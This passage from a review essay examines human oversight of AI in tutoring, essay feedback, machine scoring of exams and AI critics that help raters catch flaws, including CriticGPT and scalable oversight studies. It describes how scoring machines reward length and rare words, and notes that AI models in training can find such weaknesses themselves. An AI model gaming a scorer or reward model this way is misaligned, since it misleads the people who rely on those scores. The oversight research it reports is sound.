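The last row comes closest to measuring learning, because the student has moved on to a new topic that builds on the previous one. LearnLM with a tutor led tutors alone by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the LearnLM Team overstate the result when they describe it as a clear advantage. The result is still encouraging, because their analysis puts the probability that LearnLM with a tutor was better at 93.6%. However, the outcome is a single multiple-choice question soon after the help, and the trial can't show what months of such tutoring would do.

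The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes. A later review found only five factual errors in the drafts. Of the changes tutors made, 44.3% concerned pace. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a student had understood the answer and wanted to move on, and tutors cut the questioning short. Another 19.5% changed the tone, for example to greet a student the tutor had helped before.

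These figures do not show that a school could do without the tutors. The questions had definite answers, and the platform gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong one. A history tutor would rarely have such information to give an AI. The tutors also said in interviews that some students became frustrated and lost interest in the question when the AI kept asking. More of them might have given up without a tutor, but the trial could not show how many because it had no group using LearnLM without supervision.

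Supervising the AI might at least save labour. After the trial, 82.4% of the tutors chose help with supporting several students at once as the AI's most useful feature. But tutors switched between the two kinds of chat within the same class period, so the LearnLM Team couldn't measure how many students a tutor could handle with each kind.

### Adding a person to an AI tutor

All the trials described so far used a human working alone as the baseline. Another group of studies starts with an AI tutor and adds a person. The AI tutors are practice programs that choose mathematics exercises to suit each student and give hints and corrections. The people are a second source of help. They watch students' progress, explain things and encourage them, but don't edit the program's feedback.

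*Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared students who had human tutors alongside a tutoring program with students who had only the program, at three sites that each used a different program. Students with human tutors spent more time on the exercises, completed more problems and mastered more skills within the program. However, the students were not randomly assigned, and progress within a program partly depends on how long students use it.

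Gurung, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes*, followed a similar arrangement for a full school year and added an outside test. Seventh-graders at one American school used a program called i-Ready. In 2023–24, undergraduate tutors joined the Monday class by video. Each tutor rotated among about four students, giving each student 5 to 8 minutes of individual help per session. Gurung and colleagues compared 356 of these students with 317 from the year before, who had used i-Ready without tutors. They weighted the earlier students so that the two groups had similar starting scores and backgrounds.

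By the end of the year, students with tutors were working on lessons 0.36 of a grade level more advanced than students without tutors, but the groups did not differ overall on the state mathematics test. The benefit seemed to depend on how much students used the program. Each additional 3.26 hours of use was associated with a test score 0.28 standard deviations higher among students with tutors, compared with 0.06 among those without.

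Tutors may make time on the program more productive, but the results can't establish this because students weren't assigned to use the program for more or fewer hours. A tutor's encouragement may also have changed which students put in the extra hours, and keener students tend to score better anyway. The comparison with the previous year has a similar weakness. Gurung and colleagues say the tutors were the only major change in teaching, but the later group also had four teachers instead of three, and matching students on their backgrounds can't correct for that.

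The tutors' effect on effort also faded. At the start of the year, students with tutors spent 1.68 hours a month on i-Ready, compared with 1.37 for the others, but the gap shrank by about 0.08 hours each month. At that rate it would close after about four months.

Adding people also costs much more than the software alone. Gurung and colleagues price i-Ready at $30 per student per subject each year, and report costs of $397 to $700 per student for earlier programmes that combined software with human tutors. Intensive human tutoring costs $3,500 to $4,300. A school could buy the software for at least 13 students for the price of one place in a combined programme. Given this difference in cost, it matters that the study found no overall gain on the state test, although it wasn't strong enough to rule one out.

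### AI feedback on its own

The case for replacing human feedback with AI feedback rests largely on studies that compare the two directly. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa and others, 2026) is a meta-analysis of such studies, covering students' performance, their opinions of the feedback and their attitudes to learning. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) cites it as evidence that AI feedback can achieve outcomes comparable to human feedback when it suits the task and the assessment method.

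A teacher deciding whether to let an AI write her comments would need to know whose feedback the AI had matched, since human feedback can come from a classmate or an experienced teacher. In their review of earlier work, Lu and colleagues say that much of the favorable evidence for AI feedback comes from comparisons with no feedback or with feedback from novices, and that experts' comments tend to be better than AI's. They cite a study by Qi Lu and others in which students who didn't know who had written the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'.

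AI seems to do better in mathematics. The LearnLM Team cite a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari which found that ChatGPT's help produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors. But quality control may matter even in mathematics, since in an earlier study the same pair rejected 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints as too poor.

Many comparisons are also short, and many measure only students' opinions of the feedback. Karjus and colleagues, based mainly at Tallinn University, instead followed 283 first-year students at an Estonian university for a semester in autumn 2025. Each week the students wrote a short essay reflecting on a lecture, pasted it into a chatbot of their choice with a prompt from the course, and handed in the essay with the AI's feedback and a sentence or two on whether it had helped. Most used ChatGPT. Teaching assistants marked the homework, but students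 didn't have to revise their essays after reading the AI's comments.

Karjus and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the 2,988 student responses. It classed 57% as finding the feedback helpful, 34% as mixed and 9% as unhelpful. The share of students who said that the AI had given them something they could act on fell from 67% in the first week to 43% in the thirteenth. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% in week 12. Students may have become better judges of feedback, or they may have been tired of the task.

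The students' essays showed little sign of becoming more reflective. About 94% described an experience without seriously considering other points of view, and students who called the feedback helpful didn't write deeper essays the next time. The marking scheme gave them little reason to, since 70% of the homework got full marks. The study had no comparison group that received a teacher's comments or no feedback, so it can't show whether AI feedback made the essays better or worse.

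The researchers also ran the essays through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 8.5% of the essays as probably AI-generated in the first week and 40.3% in the last. Pangram doesn't officially support Estonian, but in a small check it correctly separated 25 human texts from 25 AI-generated ones. If the trend is roughly right, then by the end of the semester the chatbots were often commenting on essays that a chatbot had written. Chatbots may also have written some of the students' evaluations of the feedback. A school that handed feedback over to AI because of such evaluations could be relying on the opinions of students who had done little of the work.

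### Comparisons still to be made

The table shows which arms each study had. "Both" means that a person and an AI each had a part in helping the student.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Both | Outcome | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (FeedbackWriter) | Yes | No | Yes | Revised essays, scored by AI; optional quiz | By course section, then swapped |
| Wang and colleagues (Tutor CoPilot) | Yes | No | Yes | Exit tickets; end-of-year test | By tutor |
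| LearnLM Team | Yes | No | Yes | Questions in the same unit and the next | By student for hints or chat, then by chat |
| Thomas and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Time, problems and skills in the program | No |
| Gurung and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Level of lessons; state test | No |
| Karjus and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Students' opinions; depth of essays | No |

None of these studies compares feedback from people alone, from AI alone and from both together. Their results can't be combined to fill this gap, because the tasks, the AI systems and the people's jobs all differ. Assistants using FeedbackWriter did better with economics essays than assistants working alone, and human tutors improved on practice software by some measures, but neither result shows how FeedbackWriter would have done without the assistants.

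The closest study to a three-way comparison is by Pahi and others (2024), cited in the FeedbackWriter paper. It found that combined feedback was technically better than the AI's alone and better than teachers' alone at spotting gaps in students' work. Those are judgements of the comments, though, and the FeedbackWriter trial shows that better comments and revisions can leave quiz scores unchanged. Stanford University's SCALE initiative, which reviews research on tutoring, finds that the evidence is more limited when people are less directly involved.

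The FeedbackWriter study could fairly easily add the missing AI-only group by sending a third group of students the AI's comments without a person reading them first. Lu and colleagues call for such a direct comparison. The most informative outcome would be how well students write a new essay some weeks later without help, as marked by people who don't know which group each student was in.

The third group would also free all the hours that assistants now spend on comments. Michigan's researchers are looking into whether AI support could give assistants more time for office hours and individual help. A course could have the AI comment on every draft by itself while the assistants spend those hours talking to struggling students. None of these trials compared that arrangement with one in which assistants use the same hours to check and edit the AI's comments.

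## Machine scoring of exam essays, alone and beside human markers

An exam board can report a machine's score as an essay's only score, or average it with a human marker's score. It can also report the human's score and use the machine's only as a check, calling in a second human when the two scores differ by too much.

Suppose a human marker gives an essay 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, the machine gives it 5.5, and a second human would give it 5. The student gets 5.5 if the machine marks alone and 4.75 under the averaging rule, which does not use the second human. Under the checking rule, the second human marks the essay because the first two scores differ by 1.5, and the student gets the average of the two human scores, 4.5. The machine's score is not included in that average, but without it she would have got 4.

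The table adds two more invented essays and assumes that the checking rule allows a gap of less than half a point.

| Essay | First human | Machine | Second human | Machine alone | Averaging | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Padded with long words | 4 | 4.4 | Not called | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Fluent nonsense | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If students tailor their essays to raise the machine's score, they gain the full increase when the machine marks alone and half of it when its score is averaged with a human marker's. When the machine's score is used only to check the human's, an inflated score leads only to a second human reading, which may give a higher or lower mark than the first.

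The two rules also let different mistakes into the mark. Averaging reduces a human marker's random mistakes but adds half of every machine mistake to the mark. Checking keeps the machine's mistakes out but leaves small human ones in, because a marker who gives 4 to an essay worth 4.4 triggers no second reading. Neither rule helps when the human and the machine make the same mistake.

The methods differ in cost because they need different numbers of human readings. For 100,000 essays, two human markers per essay means 200,000 readings. Averaging one human score with the machine's needs 100,000. Using the machine to check one human marker needs 100,000 plus another for every essay on which the two scores differ too much, so 120,000 if that happens with a fifth of the essays. A machine working alone needs human readings only to build and test it.

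A worse machine therefore makes checking more expensive, but not necessarily less accurate. ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, tested this with its essay-scoring program, e-rater. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) biased the program to simulate training it on a weaker group of candidates. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, yet agreement on the overall writing score went up, probably because more essays got a second human reader.

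### The GRE and the TOEFL

ETS has used all three rules or something close to them. The GRE gained its writing section in 2002. According to PowerScore, a test-preparation company, ETS began checking human scores with e-rater in 2008, with a threshold of half a point. According to an ETS explainer, its researcher Brent Bridgeman proposed the idea in 2004. The second reader would find out whether tiredness had affected the first marker or something in the essay had misled the machine. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the same rule for the revised GRE.

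Later Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for what ETS calls contributory scoring, in which the machine's score counts towards the result. According to PrepScholar's guide for candidates, *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, the GRE averages the human and machine scores if they "closely agree". If they don't, a second human marks the essay and the machine's score doesn't count. The essay with scores of 4, 5.5 and 5 would presumably get 4.5, as under checking. With this safeguard, a candidate can still gain by writing to get a high machine score, but only while that score stays close to the human's.

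The TOEFL, ETS's test of English for people who want to study abroad, has moved further toward machine scoring. According to the independent blog TOEFL Resources, a human and an AI traditionally both scored every spoken and written response. The blog noticed the change in a document in which ETS said that AI manages most of the scoring and people review a sample. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* states that the company's AI engine will score the Speaking and Writing responses in the new version of the test, in use since January 2026.

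The same document calls human rating a critical component of the process because the engines learn from human ratings, as Page's program did in the 1960s. ETS's *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024) describes other ways ETS involves people, including human scoring of a set of test items, a pilot test of the AI's scores, and reviews for fairness and bias. Magoosh's *How to Improve Your TOEFL Writing Score (2026 Format)* adds that human raters check the AI's accuracy. Only a machine scores the responses that these checks don't cover.

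### Texas and Pearson

Texas turned to machine scoring because it had redesigned its STAAR state tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The state education agency estimated that continuing with full human scoring would have cost $15–20 million, according to the San Antonio Report.

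The engine was trained on about 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring. According to the Texas Education Agency, the engine scores every answer first in the live test, and then at least 25% go to human scorers, whose scores are also used to monitor the engine. The 25% includes answers the engine scored with low confidence (a form of routing, which has its own section) and answers with a "condition code". *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional education service centre, lists the reasons for a code: the answer is blank, too short, in another language, mostly copied from the reading passage, or full of ideas that the engine doesn't recognise.

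An agency spokesman told The Gatesville Messenger that the engine would "augment the work of human scorers". That fairly describes the scoring operation as a whole, but the engine scores up to three-quarters of the answers without a human, so for most students it replaces human scorers.

Pearson, the British education company, went in the opposite direction from ETS. In 2025 it added human markers to PTE Academic, its test of English for study and migration, which was already scored mainly by AI. AI still scores every response, but a human expert now also reviews the content of answers to seven types of question, including the essay. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a second human makes the final judgement if the two scores differ. On the example essay, that would give 5 if the second human kept to her own view. Only AI scores pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson presents as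 protection for candidates worried about how a person might judge their accent.

This reverses the checking rule, since the human checks the machine. Pearson says the purpose is to better detect copied or unoriginal responses. A candidate who recites a memorised answer may produce excellent English that has little to do with the question, and a person reading for content is well placed to notice. Pearson insists that human review remains a small part of the process and gives no figures for how often the human and the AI disagree.

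### What England forbids

England's exam regulator would not allow the Texas design for GCSEs or A levels, on a natural reading of its rules. Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). It gave as reasons that the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, that AI marking could be biased or inaccurate, and that it is difficult to see how an AI arrived at a mark.

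The ban still stands. In January 2026 Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs the same week that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, but could be useful for spotting odd patterns in examiners' marking. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

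How hard it is to challenge a mark depends on the type of machine that gave it. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, separates older engines, which compute a mark from features that their designers chose, from language models. Experts can trace how an older engine reached its mark, and the engine gives the same essay the same mark every time. A language model's mark may be impossible to trace and may change from one run to the next. A student who appealed could get a different mark from a second run, with no way to tell which mark was better founded.

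Ofqual does not allow AI to mark alone, but it hasn't settled how much a human must do. Williamson considers a hypothetical system with AI as the main marker, in which people might second-mark every script, second-mark some, or only monitor the statistics. She leaves open how much involvement would be enough for accountability. The same question already arises in coursework, which teachers mark. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a news summary, the exam boards' joint council lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help with marking, but never as the sole or primary marker. A head of innovation at a London school called this preposterous, because nobody has shown that general chatbots mark fairly. The council and Ofqual replied that expert human oversight must remain. Even so, teachers could rely too heavily on the AI, and the finished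 mark would not show it.

### What agreement between markers measures

Testing bodies usually defend a scoring machine by showing how well it agrees with human markers. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays to which two markers give the same score. Some reports also count scores one point apart as agreement. This is generous on a short scale, because a marker who gives every essay a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 is never more than a point out.

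Markers can also agree by luck. Suppose two markers each give 60% of essays a 3 and the rest a 4, without reading any of them. They will agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the essays. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck).

If two real markers with the same habits agree on 76% of essays, then κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Essay researchers often use a weighted version of κ that squares the gap between the scores, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

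Correcting for chance agreement can change how impressive a figure looks. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, doesn't name the project or describe the questions. If they were one-mark questions that 90% of students answered correctly, a machine that gave everyone the mark would agree 90% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, would be zero. The association is more convincing when it argues that machines shouldn't be expected to be perfect, because human markers tire and their standards drift.

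Kappa is calculated over all the essays, so a good value can hide poor agreement on one group. Suppose a machine agrees with human markers on 90% of 10,000 essays, 500 of them by students still learning English. The machine could agree on only 60% of those 500 and still reach 90% overall by agreeing on 91.6% of the rest. The direction of the errors also matters. If the machine's scores for the 500 are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the group's average can still be about right, but if nearly all the errors are too low, the average will be too low as well.

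Williamson notes that studies have found AI marking to perform differently across demographic groups. On the GRE, e-rater's average scores for essays from certain groups differed notably from human markers' scores. This did not harm candidates' reported scores because ETS was using e-rater only as a check at the time. If e-rater had been the only marker, the reported scores would have included these differences.

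It is also hard to tell from agreement alone why a machine agrees with human markers. In an ordinary batch of exam essays, the longer ones tend to be better, so a machine that mostly rewards length can agree with them quite well without assessing the argument at all. This agreement lasts only while students keep writing the same way. Williamson concludes that, besides agreement with human marks, an exam board needs evidence that the machine's marks reflect what the exam is supposed to assess.

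### Zeros in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025, machine scoring gave incorrect scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%) in the Massachusetts state tests, known as MCAS, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). If the machine had scored every other essay perfectly, it would have agreed exactly with a perfect marker on 99.8% of essays, and no exam board would have been alarmed by that rate. The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said that it had affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

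In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, a protest against the system, Kang says that people look at only 10% of the essays. If that 10% is a random sample, it would have included about 140 of the bad scores among 75,000 essays. Reviewers could have found them by looking for large gaps on single essays, but the bad scores would have barely changed the overall agreement.

A teacher in Lowell noticed scoring errors in mid-July, after Massachusetts sent preliminary results to districts. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. She found one score off by one point and another off by two, and raised the third from zero to six out of seven. Essays in grades 3 to 5 can earn four points for developing ideas and three for correct English, so the machine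 had given this student no points for either. ClassCloud, an education-software vendor, writes in its newsletter that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the AI had deducted points from students who quoted the passage without quotation marks.

Cognia, the company that runs the scoring, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others, and the matter was closed by early August. The department said it sends out preliminary results so that districts can report discrepancies. This safeguard caught the errors before the scores became final, but it relies on somebody thinking that a score looks too low, and a teacher has much less reason to query a weak essay that got six.

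In Texas, people disagreed about whether there had been an error at all. After machine scoring began there in December 2023, educators saw more essays scored zero. They told the Defender Network that the state education agency had neither explained the new system properly nor piloted it, and that the zeros contradicted its claim that the machine scored like a person. Gina Hinojosa, a state legislator, wrote to the education commissioner in protest. According to The Dallas Express, an agency spokesman replied that officials had told the legislative committee about the plan in August 2022.

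The Texas Education Agency said of the zeros that the redesign had changed the essay questions and rubrics, which affected scores whether a person or the machine did the marking. This could well be right. The redesign came before the machine, so for some months people marked essays using the new rubrics. A similar share of zeros in those months would support the agency's explanation, provided that similar students sat the tests. A more direct test would be to have people re-mark a random sample of the essays the machine gave zero, without seeing its scores. Some districts planned to review essays with zeros, and the agency offered them extra information about how those essays had been scored.

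The Texas Education Agency also published a technical study of the following spring's tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which concludes that the scoring is accurate, reliable and fair. Every question met the performance criteria on the full random sample. The engine did badly on answers it had flagged as uncertain, which the agency takes as a sign that it flags the right ones. People score the flagged answers, so those errors are less worrying. But if the engine confidently and wrongly gave a few students a zero, those cases would hardly show in a random sample.

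People and simpler software make scoring mistakes too. In a later review, Texas experts changed the scores of some very short typed answers, which raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency told The Texas Tribune that its automated scoring engine had not marked any of those answers.

### Nonsense with high marks

Les Perelman, a long-standing critic of machine scoring, helped build the BABEL Generator to show that an essay can score well while meaning very little. The program turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. In 2014 he pasted one of its essays into MY Access!, a writing tutor that used the same scoring technology as the second reader in a major business-school admission test. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that the essay scored 5.4 out of 6.

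Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, says that the essays consistently got high scores from other programs too, including e-rater. For a later test of e-rater, which gave longer essays higher scores, he generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their sentences together to make a longer one. The National Education Policy Center, summarising the results, says that the program rewarded length, many paragraphs and rare words, among other things. It missed some glaring grammatical mistakes and did not assess the argument.

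Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor, researchers at ETS, wrote in 2018 that they expected scoring engines to give BABEL's essays unfairly high scores, and they built a detector for them. ETS received a patent on the method in 2023. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* argues that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since BABEL was a research tool and no student could have used it in the exam. He had meant to show that an essay can have the features a machine counts without being well written, and detecting BABEL's essays doesn't fix that.

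Perelman is right about the detector, but his test is evidence mainly against machines that mark alone. On the GRE, a human marker's very low score for a BABEL essay would be enough to exclude the machine's score. This safeguard doesn't catch students who write a sensible essay but, on a coach's advice, make it longer and use rarer words. The machine's score for a padded essay may rise by only a few tenths of a point, which is too little to bring in a second human marker. If the human and machine scores are then averaged, the student's final score rises by half that amount. AI models in training can find such weaknesses without a coach, as a later section explains.

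## AI critics that show human raters the flaws in an answer

Human raters, like essay-scoring machines, can overrate polished work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files in a folder called /safedir and refuses all others. ChatGPT's code is tidy and looks right, but it checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir", so it would also accept a file in a folder called /safedir-old. A rater who misses this flaw may prefer the code to a clumsier version that is secure.

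Suppose raters compare 100 such pairs and choose the tidy code unless they notice its security hole. If they notice it 30 times, 70 labels favour the insecure code. Under the formula for preference labels, a reward model that fits those labels scores the insecure code 0.85 higher. Training then makes the chatbot write more code like it. If the raters noticed the hole 60 times, the secure code would score 0.41 higher instead.

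Before a human rater gives a verdict, an AI critic reads the question and the answer, quotes the passages it objects to and explains what is wrong with them. Here OpenAI's critic quoted the line with the check and pointed out that a similarly named folder would get past it. A rater can test that claim in a minute, even if finding the flaw herself would have taken an hour.

A critic also leaves the verdict to the rater, which matters because people tend to adopt a verdict the AI suggests. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a trial with 410 annotators, people who saw the AI's suggested labels chose labels closer to the AI's and saved no time. A critique can still mislead raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that raters relied too much on an AI when they saw its explanations, confidence and labels, but trusted it more appropriately when they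 saw only evidence.

### Critiques of summaries in 2022

OpenAI first tried the idea on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. When one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the summary should have mentioned the setting was a video game.

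For each question the researchers collected three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person hid a flaw. Six other people then looked for flaws, with no time limit. Two read each summary, one with the model's help and one without. The reader with help saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt them with a click and then edit them.

Readers with help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. For training, the drop in ratings matters more than the number of flaws found.

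Readers might simply have accepted bad suggestions, as they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. But they also found more of the deliberately hidden flaws, 45% with help and 27% without. The people who had hidden the flaws judged the readers' other critiques, and considered 71% of those made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without. The additional critiques were therefore about as sound as the rest, although most of them concerned minor faults.

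The critic did this even though raters found its critiques substantially less helpful than human ones. People were still the better judges in 2022, and Vaccaro and colleagues later found that combinations of people and AI tend to do best when that is the case. But the experiment did not test the critic alone. Saunders and colleagues had also first asked people to compare answers, as raters do for preference labels, but dropped that task because it was harder to work with.

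### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Training a critic on ordinary answers is hard because the people who rate its critiques may not know whether an obscure complaint is true or what the critique missed. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by having people deliberately insert bugs into the code.

Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the code she had altered, three from models and one made from her own description. She rated whether each critique caught her bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether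 it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall.

The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF on the overall ratings, except that these raters already knew where a bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic.

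Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also invented more. To control this, McAleese and colleagues added a search. The program makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, generates four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats the process, until it has 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward + *λ* × number of quoted passages,

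where *λ* is a setting that people choose. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 3.0 and one with five comments has 2.4. With *λ* at 0.1 the short critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9, and with *λ* at 0.3 the long one wins by 3.9 to 3.6.

Nobody knew which setting would produce the best chatbot. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect separate training labels for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

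### Human, critic and both

The contractors who wrote critiques for the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. Those helped by the critic started with its comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

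McAleese and colleagues found that the critic alone caught many more inserted bugs than people alone did. They compared the critic alone, people alone, and people using the critic on a different set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already caught once.

| | Human alone | Critic alone | Human with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About the same as critic alone |
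| Nitpicks and invented bugs | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a critique by a human alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

In the last row, 50% would mean no preference. The two percentages are too close to rank the critic against the team, and the researchers' summary of preference rates doesn't compare them directly. A person had already found every bug in this set, which gave people an advantage, but unaided contractors still came last on coverage. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They also thought some people could surely beat the critic.

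The critic alone covered as many serious problems as the team, which is an argument for replacing human reviewers. The case for keeping them is that the critic also invented bugs, each of which could lead a rater to mark down correct code. Lowering *λ* would also reduce the inventions, but the critic would then miss more real bugs. At the same level of coverage, the teams invented fewer bugs than the critic did, so the people contributed something that adjusting the search could not.

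The form probably explains much of this result. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, and a person who only deletes comments can't find a bug that the critic missed. Contractors might have added more if they had reviewed the code before seeing the critique, but this would have taken another 50 minutes.

None of this measured whether raters chose the better answer. McAleese and colleagues came closest in a smaller experiment, which gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem, and the critic, an early version without the search, could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions. This is discouraging for training, because a preference label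 also records a choice between answers.

A check of real training data was more encouraging. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, another person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference must come from CriticGPT selecting suspicious answers, but choosing which answers to recheck is also useful.

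OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to build such critics into its labelling work. It also acknowledged that trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after seeing a bug the critic invented. If a critic consistently invents the same kind of bug, the resulting labelling mistakes won't cancel out. McAleese and colleagues recognised this risk but did not measure it by training one chatbot with the critic's help and another without.

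### Critics without a human reader

Much of the later research trains critics whose comments go to another model. *DeepCritic* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that human feedback is costly and difficult. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one model answers a question, a trained critic comments on the answer, and the first model revises it. The revised answers were 8.62 percentage points more accurate than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer directly.

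Training a model to write critiques can also improve its own answers. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model for correct critiques as well as correct programs, and the model scored 59.0 on a programming benchmark, 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on critiques alone produced worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

A model, like a person, can also follow a critic that is wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) trained models to accept useful criticism without giving up correct answers under harmful criticism. For a small model, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38% to 51%. This result doesn't show whether a person would judge better with the same critics.

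OpenAI now uses automatic checks in both ways, with and without a human reader. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code, neither of which CriticGPT could do. They argue that a comment to a programmer is worth making only if

*p* × time saved − time to check − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

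is positive, where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment about a serious bug that would waste an hour is then worth making if *p* is above 21%. For a flaw that would waste only 10 minutes, *p* has to be above 75%.

For this reason OpenAI made the reviewer comment sparingly, accepting that it would miss somewhat more flaws. No programmer reads the automatic checks OpenAI uses when training a model to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues want those checks to catch as much as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. If tested alone, a critic tuned to help people would therefore look worse than it could. A critic tuned for training could waste the time of the people using it.

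Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments were useful, though people can also act on a mistaken comment. Trębacz and colleagues worry more about reviews that find nothing, because a team may take a clean review as a guarantee.

### Whether people still add something

In a small experiment, people who saw AI critiques did better on multiple-choice questions than either people or the AI alone. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave graduates English and mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen2.5, a language model from China.

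| Share answered correctly | English, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 34% | 44% |
| Person who reads two AI answers | 59% | 69% |
| Person who also reads two AI critiques | 67% | 70% |
| AI with the same answers and critiques | 65% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from reading the AI's answers. The percentages are consistent with tests of 64 questions. If the tests were that long, the critiques added five correct answers in English and one in mathematics. When the AI also criticised its own critiques, people's accuracy fell to 64% and 66%.

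Professional programmers gained less from AI help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs with or without an AI review to start from. Those with the AI review found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. They concentrated on the places the AI had flagged and searched less elsewhere. A person who would have found a bug unaided may therefore no longer look for it, and counting the critic's good suggestions would not reveal this.

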